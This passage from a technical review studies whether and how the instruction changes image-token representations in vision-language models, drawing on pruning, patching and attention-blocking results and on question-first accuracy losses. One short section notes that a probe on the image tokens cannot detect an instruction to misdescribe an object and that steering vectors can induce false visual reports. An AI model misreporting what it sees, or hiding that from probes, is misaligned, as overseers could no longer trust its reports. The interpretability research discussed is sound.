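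*Focus, Don't Prune* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces PinPoint, which goes further by changing the encoder's output. PinPoint first encodes the whole image, compares overlapping regions with the instruction, and selects the best matches. It then encodes the selected regions again without the rest of the image. The vector for a word on a poster will generally differ when the encoder processes only that part of the poster. On questions about infographics, PinPoint raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score from 0.255 to 0.302 but lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's from 0.740 to 0.714, using less computation in both cases.

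The methods differ in where two questions can first produce different vectors for the same part of an image:

| Method | How it selects | Earliest possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| HoloV, without the feedback step | Visual information only | None |
| FastV, dropping after layer 2 | Attention from all other tokens | Decoder layer 3 |
| PyramidDrop | Last instruction token | First layer after the first drop |
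| DeFT on Qwen3-VL-8B | Encoder attention, then attention from text | Decoder layer 19 |
| *Find the Fungible* | Learned registers after the prompt | First layer after the midpoint |
| CRISP | Keywords from the instruction | Decoder layer 1 |
| PinPoint | Match between regions and instruction | Encoder output |

### Resolution and tiles

The proof assumes that both runs receive the same pixels. That may not hold if software prepares the image differently for different questions. For example, it might use a higher resolution for "What is the serial number?" than for "Is it day or night?"

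Changing the resolution changes the encoder's input and, in many models, the number of image tokens. When Abhinandan and colleagues resized photos for Qwen3-VL, the image took up 64 tokens at one size and 324 at another. LLaVA-NeXT cuts large images into tiles and encodes them separately, along with a smaller version of the full image. It can use up to 2,880 image tokens, five times as many as LLaVA-1.5, according to Xing and colleagues.

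If the software chooses the image resolution according to what the question asks, the question does affect the image tokens, but outside the model. A less interesting case is software that shrinks the image to fit a long question within a fixed limit on prompt length, since any text of the same length would have the same effect. An experimenter can detect both cases by comparing the pixels and the number of tiles just before the encoder. If the number of image tokens differs between runs, most tokens have no exact counterpart in the other run, so token-by-token cosine similarity makes little sense.

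### Positions and padding

Text before the image shifts the image tokens to later positions. With rotary position encoding, this shift alone does not change their representations, because the distances between the image tokens stay the same. It would change them in a model that adds a separate learned vector for each absolute position.

Padding can also change image tokens. To process several prompts together, software often adds meaningless tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. Padding at the end comes after the image, so the causal mask hides it from the image tokens. Padding at the beginning needs an extra mask. Without it, the image tokens attend to the padding, and because shorter questions get more padding, the question's length can affect the image tokens even though the question comes after the image.

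In the toy model, the image tokens 1 and 3 become 2 and 5 without padding. One unmasked padding token with the value 0 changes these results to 1.5 and about 4.33, and two change them to about 1.33 and 4. Because the amount of padding depends on the question's length, that length changes the image tokens even though the image comes first, and this artefact is easy to mistake for a real effect. An attention mask doesn't keep padding out of the state of recurrent layers, so they require a separate safeguard. Running each prompt separately without padding avoids the problem.

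### Rounding errors

Even if everything else matches, the image tokens can differ slightly because computers round numbers. Many models use a format called BF16, which stores only seven bits after the leading digit of a binary number, so the next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078125.

This makes the order of addition matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1. In the more precise FP32 format, both orders give the same result.

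Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most probable next token. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Small errors had changed an early token, which changed the rest of the answer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that GPU results usually vary because the GPU divides up additions differently depending on the batch size, not because its parallel processors finish at unpredictable moments. In one test, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave identical results every time. But multiplying a single row by a matrix gave a different result from multiplying 2,048 rows by that matrix and taking the first row of the output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic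 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the variation.

In the two-instruction experiment, each token in the prompt is a row in these matrix multiplications, so a longer question makes them larger. The two living-room questions each have five words and a question mark, so their prompts probably had the same number of tokens, which may explain why they gave bit-identical results.

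A single rounding error has little effect on cosine similarity. If an error moves a vector at right angles to itself by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its length, then

$$\cos \approx 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.004, about the largest error from rounding once to BF16, the cosine falls by only 0.000008. A drop to 0.91 would require a shift of about 46% of the vector's length. But errors can build up over many layers, and some steps can turn a tiny error into a large one. If two image tokens have almost equal scores at the cut-off for dropping tokens, rounding can determine which one the model keeps. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also change which feed-forward network processes a token.

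To tell whether a small difference is real, an experimenter needs the noise floor, the amount by which the image tokens differ when the instruction has no effect. One way to estimate it is to keep the image and question the same but change the size of the job, for example by processing the prompt alone and then in batches of 8 and 32. The largest difference at each layer estimates the noise floor there. Repeating an identical run is a weaker test because the GPU does the additions in the same order each time, so the difference may be zero. In an ordinary causal model with the image first, another option is to add neutral text after the question until the prompt is as long as the one it is being compared with. The proof rules out any real effect on the image tokens, so any remaining difference is noise.

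Differences between the two questions need to be clearly larger than this before they count as evidence. Repeating the comparison in FP32 is a useful second check, since rounding errors should become much smaller and a real effect should remain. Special software can also keep the order of addition fixed when the batch size changes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines Lab's version of this software makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower and that its results still depend on the type of GPU. Both runs should therefore use the same type.

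## How answers depend on the instruction when image tokens do not

When the image comes first in a causal decoder, the living-room photo produces the same image tokens for "What sport is on TV?" as for "What is the cat doing?" The model can still answer both questions correctly because it computes the answer at the last position of the prompt, after the image and the question. The answers can differ because the question changes what this position and the other text positions take from the image tokens.

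### Reading from a fixed store

Consider a text position $t$ after the image. Leaving out any text before the image, one attention head gives it

$$a_t = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} w_{tj}(q)\, v_j \; + \sum_{j \in \text{text},\; j \le t} w_{tj}(q)\, v_j(q)$$

In the first sum, the values $v_j$ and their keys don't depend on the question $q$, but the weights do, because they also depend on the query at position $t$.

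Suppose the image has one token for the television, with key (2, 0) and value 10, and one for the cat, with key (0, 2) and value −10. The question about sport produces the query (1, 0) at a text position. If we ignore scaling and the text tokens, the scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the text position receives about 7.6. The question about the cat produces the query (0, 1), which swaps the weights, so the text position receives about −7.6. The image tokens' keys and values are the same in both cases.

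In selective reading, the instruction affects what later positions take from the image tokens without changing the tokens' hidden states. Rewriting the image tokens would change those hidden states, and therefore the keys and values that later positions use. Some cross-attention designs separate selective reading from rewriting by keeping image features outside the text sequence.

Selective reading can take place over several layers. Each decoder layer has its own keys and values for the image, and a text position's query in layer 10 can depend on what that position read in layers 1 to 9. A model could therefore find the cat in one layer and look up its posture in a later one.

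### Blocking attention between groups of tokens

Zhang and colleagues traced this reading in four models from the older LLaVA series, with the image placed before the question. They used six types of question about photos, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", averaging about 920 examples per type. They analysed only questions that the models answered correctly.

To test a connection, they set its mask entries to minus infinity in a window of nine neighbouring layers, then moved the window through the decoder. At each step they recorded the relative change in the probability of the original answer. A change of −60%, for example, would take a probability of 0.90 down to 0.36. The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

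| Blocked connection | Layers with the largest effect | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question tokens reading the image | 0–4 | About −60% on average |
| Question tokens reading the image | Around 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Last position reading the question | Middle layers | Up to about −30% |
| Last position reading the image | None | Negligible for most question types |

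To find out which parts of the image inform the question tokens, Zhang and colleagues divided the image tokens by whether they overlapped the objects mentioned in the question. Blocking the rest of the image hurt the model's answers most in the lowest layers, while blocking the objects hurt them most around layer 10. They concluded that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole picture and later receive details of the relevant objects. This information then moves from the question tokens to the last position, where the probability of the correct word rises in the middle layers from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type.

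Zhang and colleagues also tried windows of 1 to 15 layers and found the same overall pattern, although the two drops merged as the window grew.

The interpretation of the early stage as "general" information is less certain. An image token outside an object's outline can still carry information about that object, because the encoder mixes information across patches. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this with pictures of coloured squares. Swapping whole strips of image tokens between two pictures changed the model's answers about the order of the squares. Swapping only the tokens on the squares didn't reliably change the answers, so the background tokens held some of the information about the order.

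The layer numbers also vary between models, because the mask determines only which way information can flow between image and question, and training determines the layers in which it does. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, gave InternVL2-76B a photo and the prompt "describe the image", and found that the middle layers mattered most and the early ones contributed little. *FlowMM* (2025) reports that image and text tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B pay little attention to each other in the shallow layers. These results don't directly contradict those for LLaVA, since low attention doesn't rule out a large effect, but they are a reason not to treat layers 0–4 and 10 as a general rule.

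Kaduri and colleagues also blocked attention to the image in every layer and compared the objects in the new description with those in the original, using an F1 score, where 1 means a perfect match. The score was 0.4 when they blocked only the generated words from attending to the image, and zero when they blocked only the prompt text. The hidden states for even a generic phrase like "describe the image" had come to contain a rough summary of the photo.

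### Swapping the picture partway through the model

Blocking a connection tests whether a model can work without it, but the model may normally use that connection and switch to another only when it is blocked. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) therefore used causal patching instead in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B.

They took pairs of images that had different correct answers to the same question, such as a circle and a square for "What is the shape of the object in the image?" They ran the model on both and saved the hidden states. Then they ran the first image again, but at a chosen layer they swapped in the second image's hidden states for either all the image tokens, all the question tokens or the final token. If the answer changed from "circle" to "square", the swapped states carried the information the model was using at that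 point.

The restoration score measures how far the answer moves:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{counterfactual}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of the second image's answer. Suppose "square" has a probability of 0.05 with the circle image, 0.85 with the square image, and 0.65 after the replacement. The score is then 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75.

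For object recognition, replacing the image tokens gave a high score throughout the network, while replacing the question tokens had no effect at any layer. The object's identity reached the final token directly from the image tokens. For questions about spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another, replacing the image tokens changed the answer in the early layers. In the middle layers, the information moved to the question tokens and reached the final token through them, so replacing the image tokens after that point no longer changed the answer.

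Salazar and colleagues also replaced the question tokens in all layers at once, so that the text carried information about one image and the image tokens represented the other. The table shows how often the answer followed the text:

| Task | Simple shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Relating two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Locating one object in the image | 0.0% | 89.9% |

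The model used the direct route to locate simple shapes and the text route to locate objects in natural images. For natural images, replacing the question tokens in the middle layers gave restoration scores close to 1. The routes may differ because the model has to find the object in a cluttered scene before it can output the object's position.

The instruction can also change the route by which visual information reaches the answer, without changing the image tokens. When the prompt listed the possible answers, object recognition shifted towards the text route. Paraphrasing the question without changing the task did not cause this shift.

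Salazar and colleagues then also blocked the final token from attending to the image. This barely affected recognition, even though patching had shown that recognition normally relies on that connection. The question tokens had also picked up the object's identity and could supply it instead. In another test, the model received random noise as its image, along with question-token states saved from a run with the real picture. It still recognised the object for 81.9% of natural images.

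This may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw so little effect when they blocked the last position from reading the image. But the explanation fits Qwen3-VL better than LLaVA. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the question tokens from reading the image cut shape-recognition accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Patching results had suggested that this model also uses the direct route for recognition, but if that route worked, accuracy should not have fallen so far.

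All of these experiments used answers of a single word or phrase, and models may use other routes to produce captions or long chains of reasoning. Each pair used the same question with different pictures. The image tokens differed because the pixels did, so a high restoration score for image tokens is not evidence that an instruction can change them.

### Attention maps and differences at text positions

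Many papers show a model's attention as a heat map over the photo. The map shows the weights $w_{tj}$ from a text position to the image tokens. In an image-first causal model, these weights can change completely with the question while every image token stays the same. A map that highlights the cat for one question and the television for another therefore doesn't show that the model represents the picture differently.

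Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, tracked this attention as four models generated their answers. Each prompt paired a photo of a fruit with an unrelated maths puzzle, and the models had to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. Attention to the image peaked as they produced the fruit's name and fell as they worked on the puzzle. The pattern reversed when the instruction reversed the order of the tasks.

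The answer depended on this peak. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Gupta and colleagues blocked the model's access to the image just as it was about to name the fruit, and accuracy fell from 64.9% to 15.0%. Blocking access a few words earlier, during "The fruit in the image is", did not reduce accuracy. The image comes before the instruction in this model's prompt, so the image tokens were the same in either task order and at every step of the answer, but the model used them at different times.

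Differences in hidden states at text positions also don't show that the instruction changed the image tokens. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input, and find "cat" at the last position under one question and "football" under the other. The text positions have received different information from the same image tokens. To show that the instruction changed the image tokens, the researcher would have to find a difference at the image positions.

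### Instructions to ignore or misdescribe an object

The instruction after the photo might be "Describe the room but don't mention the cat" or "Say that the cat is a dog". The proof implies that the image tokens contain the same information about the cat under either instruction as under an honest request, though this is an inference, not an experimental finding. Any suppression must therefore happen downstream, at the text positions or in the generated answer. The text positions might never pick up the information about the cat, or they might pick it up and the model might then leave it out of the answer.

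For the same reason, a probe that receives only the image tokens gives identical results whether the instruction asks for a truthful description or a false one. It might show that the image tokens represent the cat, which someone could compare with the model's answer. But detecting the instruction to lie requires looking at the text positions or the output.

The inference doesn't cover instructions placed before the image, such as one in the system prompt, or changes to the weights through fine-tuning.

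Behavioural tests alone can't show where in a model the suppression occurs. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 medical images and asked four closed models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but mentioned it in nearly all open descriptions. Shin attributes such omissions to the instruction's effect on what the models report. That is plausible, but the preprint measured only outputs, and the models' attention masks are not public. If GPT-4o has a causal mask and received the image before the instruction, its image tokens were the same in both conditions.

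Work on text-only models suggests that suppression may leave traces even downstream. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept a model had to avoid remained recoverable from its hidden states, even when the prompt never named it. One interpretation is that the model needs some representation of the concept to avoid mentioning it. The same may not hold for an object in a photo, which would need its own test.

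Changes at text positions can also make a model report things that aren't in the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, gave Gemma-3-27B a plain grey image and added a vector for a concept such as "dog" to the hidden states at the answer positions, leaving the image tokens unchanged. When the vector was 20% as long as the hidden state, the model named the concept as the main visible object in 22.7% of trials. At twice that length, it did so in 51%. The result shows that a model can give a false visual report without a false image representation, although adding a vector is very different from giving an instruction.

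### Information that the model has but does not use

Even when the image tokens are the same for every instruction, the model may not use the information in them. The tokens may also lack the relevant detail, in which case it is missing for every question.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this with 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 138 of the normal images correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit.

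They then trained probes to read the count from the hidden state at the final prompt position. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar but wrong count, such as "two legs", a probe at some middle layer assigned the correct count a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, this happened in 62.5% of such cases. In those cases, the visual detail had reached the position that produces the answer from the image tokens.

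A probe can sometimes extract information that doesn't affect the output, so Zhou and colleagues also swapped hidden states at the final prompt position between the normal and edited images. In the 3-billion-parameter model, swaps in the early and middle layers barely moved the output towards the edited count. The effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36, mostly because of that layer's attention step, and stayed large through the last layer.

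A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the details of the image, either. Zhou and colleagues gradually blurred the images in several benchmarks. On RePOPE, which asks whether particular objects are present, about half of the answers never changed, even when the blur had made object outlines indistinguishable. More than 90% of those unchanged answers were correct.

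## What happens when the instruction comes before the image

When a user types a question and then uploads a photo, the question comes before the image tokens in the decoder's sequence. A causal mask then lets every image token attend to the question, so the same photo can produce different image-token representations for different questions, and experiments confirm that it does. But most of the models that researchers have tested answer less accurately in this order, and the reason isn't settled.

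### One path opens and another closes

Leaving out any other text, attention at image token $i$ in the first decoder layer computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j \in \text{question}} w_{ij}(q)\, v_j(q) \; + \sum_{j \in \text{image},\; j \le i} w_{ij}(q)\, v_j$$

The question adds its own values to the result through the first sum. It also changes the weights in the second sum, because the softmax divides a total weight of one between the question and the image. From the second layer on, the image tokens' values depend on the question too, so an image token can also pick up information about the question from other image tokens.

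The vision encoder and the connector receive no text, so the instruction can first change the image-token representations in decoder layer 1. A researcher who records the image keys and values in that layer will find them the same for every question, because each layer computes its keys and values before it applies attention. The image hidden states after layer 1 can differ.

Putting the question first also prevents its tokens from attending to the image, so their hidden states are the same for every picture. The earlier proof applies here with the roles of image and question reversed. When the image came first in the LLaVA models that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues studied, the question tokens collected details of the relevant objects and passed them to the last position. Salazar and colleagues found that information about spatial relations took the same route in Qwen3-VL-4B. With the question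 first, only the image tokens and the few tokens after them can combine the question with the picture.

### How far the image tokens move

In the living-room experiment by Abhinandan and colleagues, the cosine similarity between the image tokens for the two questions stayed at 1.000 when the image came first. When the question came first, the similarity fell to 0.825 by the last layer, which corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees, but this result comes from a single image.

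Their other measurement covers more images, from the NaturalBench benchmark, but makes a slightly different comparison, between the image tokens at layer 18 and those from the image alone. With the question first, the mean cosine similarity was 0.86, and it was as low as 0.62 in the most affected patches. Those prompts also contained the system prompt, which lowered the mean to 0.91 by itself, so the question is responsible for only part of the shift.

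For the living-room photo, Abhinandan and colleagues also looked at the direction of the shift. They subtracted the image-only hidden states $b$ from those under each question:

$$e_q = h(q) - b$$

The vectors $e_q$ for the two questions were 92–96% the same, and only about 5% of each was specific to its question. The researchers interpret the shared part as a general signal that a question is present. The shared part may also include the effect of the system prompt, if the baseline omitted the prompt as it did in the other measurement.

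The two questions changed the image tokens in almost the same places, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two maps. The question about the cat didn't mainly change the tokens that cover the cat. The question-specific part of the change remained spread across the picture even after corrections for the shared shift and for outlier dimensions. Abhinandan and colleagues suggest that DeepStack may contribute to this by adding visual features at several depths, but they didn't test that.

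Reading the same hidden states with a different method, the logit lens, gave much more localised results. The logit lens passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's final normalisation and output matrix to show what word the model would predict from it. At layer 28, image tokens from the football crowd decoded to words such as "Barcelona" and "stadium", and those from the cat decoded to "asleep" and "striped". Cat words had 8.6 times as much probability inside the cat's bounding box as outside it. The ratio for words about sport and television was 5.4.

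With the question first, these word probabilities differed between the two questions. But the direction of the difference was not stable, so the experiment doesn't show that asking about the cat makes the cat's tokens more cat-like.

In another example, the question was whether an adult was chasing a child. Some patches decoded to "boy" and "running" when the image came first, but to "ahead" and "chase" when the question came first. Abhinandan and colleagues describe this as the question steering perception. A less interesting possibility is that the image tokens, which can now attend to the question, copied words from it. One could distinguish between these explanations by asking about something that isn't in the picture and checking whether the image tokens decode to its name.

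The mask allows this influence from the first layer, but a trained model may barely use it in many of its layers. As described earlier, the image tokens in Gemma-4 12B barely responded to a caption before layer 12. Gan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models*, found that image tokens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B paid little attention to the text before them.

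### Text that makes the image tokens more useful

A change in the image tokens could help the model, harm it or make no difference. Liu and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-OneVision 7B by putting different texts before an image. They then used the image tokens' value vectors for visual tasks, without asking the model for an answer.

One task was to find the object that a phrase described. This meant comparing the vector for the phrase with each image value and selecting the closest matches. The text before the image was a caption of the photo. Another task was to match points on objects across two photos, and the text named the type of object. The last task was to divide street scenes into regions such as road and sky, and the text gave the time of day and the setting.

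To check that the content mattered, they also tried an unrelated sentence about croissants, tea and figs. For two of the tasks, they tried a wrong description as well:

| Task | No text | Relevant text | Unrelated text | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a described object | 64.8 | 65.3 | 64.4 | Not tested |
| Matching points between photos | 46.1 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Dividing up city streets by day | 69.7 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
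| Dividing up motorways at night | 63.4 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 62.1 |

Only the night-time improvement is large. The others are under one point, and each score is for the best-performing value vector among all the heads and layers, so a small gain could partly be luck in the selection. However, in every row relevant text did best, followed by no text, then unrelated text, then wrong text where it was tested. This order would be unlikely if the content of the text made no difference.

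These texts provided information about the image, and a caption might even name the object that the task is to find. The experiment shows that text can improve the image tokens for a visual task. But a question such as "What is the cat doing?" contains much less information about the photo and may not help in the same way.

### The cost in accuracy

Abhinandan and colleagues found that putting the question before the image produced worse answers in four of the five models they tested. They call this the question-first paradox, since putting the question first might be expected to help if it can improve the image tokens.

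Each NaturalBench group pairs two images with two questions, and a model gets credit only if it answers all four combinations correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B's group accuracy was 0.270 with the question first and 0.351 with the image first. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to almost everything with the question first and scored zero. Gemma-3-27B was the exception, scoring 0.232 with the question first and 0.226 with the image first, a difference well within chance. Its image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, but it is also the largest of the five models, so either property could explain the exception.

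Gupta and Gandelsman found a similar loss in three models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst case was InternVL2-8B's fall from 61.6% to 35.5% on MMStar. Without any image, the model scored 29.2%, and guessing would give about 25%. Putting the question first therefore removed most of the benefit of the picture. The order hardly mattered for captions. When the same model described 500 photos with the instruction first, 7.2% of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the photo, compared with 6.8% when the image came first. A captioning instruction is the same for every photo, so the model has less to work out from it.

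*Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?* (2026) tested fourteen models on three benchmarks and found that their predictions depended on the order of image and text.

*Where the Image Sits* (Zhang, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, testing four image positions in multiple-choice prompts across seven models and six datasets. The study took each model's answer from a single pass, by comparing the probabilities of the option letters.

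| Position of the image | Mean accuracy, seven models | Answers changed from image-first | Accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before all the text | 70.8% | – | 77.0% |
| Between a general instruction and the question | 70.9% | 4.2% | 77.6% |
| Between the question and the options | 67.4% | 18.5% | 77.6% |
| After all the text | 52.2% | 41.0% | 73.5% |

Putting the image last lowered scores by 18.6 points on average, with a drop of 9.7 points for the four Qwen models and 30.5 for the other three. Two of those three are LLaVA models, whose chat template always puts the image first. Zhang had to move the image tokens by hand for these two, so part of their drop may come from a format they weren't designed for.

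The image tokens can depend on the question in both the third and fourth rows. Yet Qwen3-VL-8B's performance did not drop in the third, where the answer options still came after the image. This is a first sign that putting the question before the image isn't harmful in itself.

Gan and colleagues found a different curve when they moved the image through the text a tenth at a time. Accuracy was highest with the image at the start, lower at the end and lowest in the middle. The results may differ because Zhang placed the image at natural breaks in the prompt, whereas a fixed fraction of the text can fall in the middle of a sentence or a list of options. Zhang also tried fixed fractions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 14.3% on a set of satellite images with the image three quarters of the way through the text, compared with 30.0% with it at the end.

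### What the answer position reads

To find out why the order matters, Abhinandan and colleagues selected 150 NaturalBench questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly with the image first and wrongly with the question first. With the question first, attention from the answer position to the question was lower than with the image first, peaking at 0.068 instead of 0.148, and attention to the image was higher, peaking at 0.237 instead of 0.094. The model settled on a wrong answer in an early layer in 41% of cases with the question first, compared with 2% with the image first. These figures exaggerate the typical difference because the researchers chose only questions where one order succeeded and the other failed.

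They then blocked attention from the answer position to the question or the image in all 36 layers. This experiment used 250 yes/no questions selected without regard to whether the model got them right. Before any blocking, accuracy was 57.6% with the question first and 58.8% with the image first. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| What the answer position could not read | Question first | Image first |
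|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| The image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text of the same length as the question | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The answer position depends directly on whichever comes second, the image or the question. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that a question placed before the image is too far from the answer position to be used properly.

The path rule suggests another interpretation. In both orders, the answer position relied on whichever part came second. That part can attend to the first, so its tokens can carry information from both. When the question comes first, blocking access to the image tokens may therefore remove information about the question as well as the image. The answer may still have depended on the question, even though blocking the question tokens had no effect.

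The experiment also can't explain the accuracy gap by itself, because the gap on these 250 questions was only 1.2 points, compared with 3.9 for single question-image pairs across the whole benchmark. It shows that the order changes the route information takes to the answer, but not that this change causes the mistakes.

Gupta and Gandelsman used patching to look for the layer where the failure occurs. They ran InternVL2-8B on the same item in both orders, copied the final token's hidden state from the image-first run into the same layer of the question-first run, and let the remaining layers run as normal. On items that the model had answered correctly only with the image first, patching before layer 17 rarely corrected the answer. The effect rose sharply around layers 18–20 and then levelled off.

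They conclude that the failure is concentrated in the middle layers. But the patch replaces only the final token's state, so it can't show where the image tokens start to differ. It shows when the final token in the successful run has collected enough information to determine the answer. Copying that token's state will then repair the other run, whether its problem began in layer 2 or layer 17. Tracing the image tokens would require replacing their hidden states, layer by layer, with states from a run with a different question.

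Their training experiment, described earlier, doesn't show where the failure occurs either. On MMStar, they adjusted a block of five layers for each test item, and the choice of block made little difference. Every block they tried, from layers 5–9 to layers 20–24, recovered more than 25 points.

### Repeating the question or the image

A prompt can contain the question both before and after the image, which Abhinandan and colleagues call question echoing. The image tokens can then depend on the first copy, and the second copy can attend to the image tokens. The second copy can't affect the image tokens, so their representations are identical to those in the question-first prompt, and the measured cosine similarity between them was 1.000.

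The prompt can also repeat both parts, in the order image, question, image, question. Only the second copy of the image can depend on the question. In the toy model from earlier sections, each layer adds to each value the mean of all the values it can see. The image tokens are 1 and 3, and the question token is 5 or −1. If the prompt is image, question, image, one layer changes the first copy to 2 and 5 for either question. It changes the second copy to 3.5 and 5.6 if the question is 5, and to 2 and 4.4 if the question is −1.

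These are the NaturalBench group accuracies that Abhinandan and colleagues report for all four prompts:

| Model | Question, image | Image, question | Question, image, question | Image, question, image, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.270 | 0.351 | 0.350 | 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.102 | 0.277 | 0.191 | 0.276 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.276 | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.393 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.123 | 0.120 | Accepts one image only |
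| Gemma-3-27B | 0.232 | 0.226 | 0.253 | 0.255 |

Repeating the question adds about 27 tokens to a prompt of 2,370, and in three of the four models with a gap it brought accuracy back to roughly the image-first level. Repeating the image as well nearly doubles the cache size and almost quadruples the attention computation over the prompt.

It is less clear whether the changed image tokens improve the answers. Compared with the ordinary image-first prompt, the echoed question made no difference to Qwen3-VL-8B on NaturalBench. It raised group accuracy on Winoground from 0.318 to 0.375, but lowered the score on open-ended questions about photos from 0.834 to 0.821. Even the Winoground gain might come only from repeating the question, not from the changed image tokens. A prompt with both copies of the question after the image would test this, since its image tokens could not depend on the question,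 but the study's ablations don't include one.

The second copy of the image may help for a reason unrelated to the question. In a causal decoder, a token from the top left of a picture can't attend to the rest, which comes later in the sequence. In the second copy, every token can attend to the whole of the first. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) gives some support to this idea. It found that models answer inconsistently when the same content moves to a different place in the image, and attributes this to a mismatch between the encoder's attention and the language model's. Adding shared information about the whole image to every image token reduced the inconsistency.

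The results for Gemma 3 complicate this explanation. Its image tokens can already attend to the whole image, so a second copy of the image should add little. It did add little on NaturalBench, but on Winoground it raised group accuracy from 0.253 to 0.318, a larger gain than Qwen3-VL-8B's rise from 0.375 to 0.403. The benefit must come partly from something else, such as a second set of image tokens that can depend on the question.

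### Competing explanations for the accuracy gap

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the echoed prompt is strong evidence that an early question does not spoil the image tokens. The echoed prompt has exactly the same image tokens as the question-first prompt, yet its accuracy is 0.350 rather than 0.270, almost equal to the image-first result. Even if the early question changed the image tokens, the model could still use them once it had the question again. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where echoing recovered only about half of the accuracy lost by putting the question first. An early question may do some harm in that model, either through the image tokens or in some other way.

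Abhinandan and colleagues favour distance as the explanation. When the question comes first, about 2,300 image tokens separate it from the answer. To test this, they shrank large images to several sizes, so that the same image took up different numbers of tokens. The gap grew from 0.05 at 64 image tokens to 0.08 at 324 and then levelled off. This fits their explanation, but the larger versions also contain more detail, which could change how much the question matters.

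However, distance doesn't easily explain two of their other results. One test used the prompt order question, image, question, image. The nearest question was a whole image away from the answer, as in the ordinary question-first prompt, but group accuracy was 0.354 instead of 0.270. Adding a third copy of the question right next to the answer left accuracy at 0.352. Repeating the image after a single question gave only about 0.28, so the extra image tokens didn't cause the improvement.

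The successful prompts all include a copy of the question after a copy of the image. Qwen3-VL-8B may normally use the question tokens to collect visual information, which it can't do unless at least some of those tokens can attend to the image. The same idea would explain why the model performed no worse when Zhang put the image between the question and the options, since the options can attend to both. This is an inference from these results, and nobody has tested it directly here. A good test would be to block the second copy of the question from attending to the image while leaving it next to the answer.

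Reasoning before answering also narrows the gap. On MMStar, Gupta and Gandelsman measured a gap of 19.0 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.2 for the version that writes out its reasoning. On RealWorldQA, the gap fell only from 6.1 to 5.0 points. The reasoning comes after both the question and the image, so its tokens can combine them, and they may restate the question close to the answer. The result therefore fits both the distance and closed-path explanations.

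Training must matter too, because Gemma 3 shows no gap even though a causal mask blocks the same path in every model. Most of these models learned mainly from prompts with the image first. Abhinandan and colleagues found slight evidence of this when they included two copies each of the image and the question. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.374 when each image came before its question and 0.354 when each question came before its image. A control by Zhang also suggests that some of the effect has little to do with the image's content. When Zhang replaced the photos with plain grey images, moving the image from the start to the end still changed 46.7% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers on one dataset.

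But it may be hard to make a model familiar with question-first prompts. Gan and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL saw plenty of mixed text and images in training and still does worse with the image last. Further fine-tuning on such data helped less than running the model in both orders at once and combining the two sets of scores for each next word, which doesn't change the weights. The image-first run uses image tokens that are the same for every question, so better answers to question-first prompts don't require better image tokens.

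Gupta and Gandelsman closed most of the gap with small weight changes, which shows that the architecture doesn't rule out good question-first answers. But each update used the model's own image-first prediction for that item as its target, so the result doesn't show that the model learned to handle the order in general.

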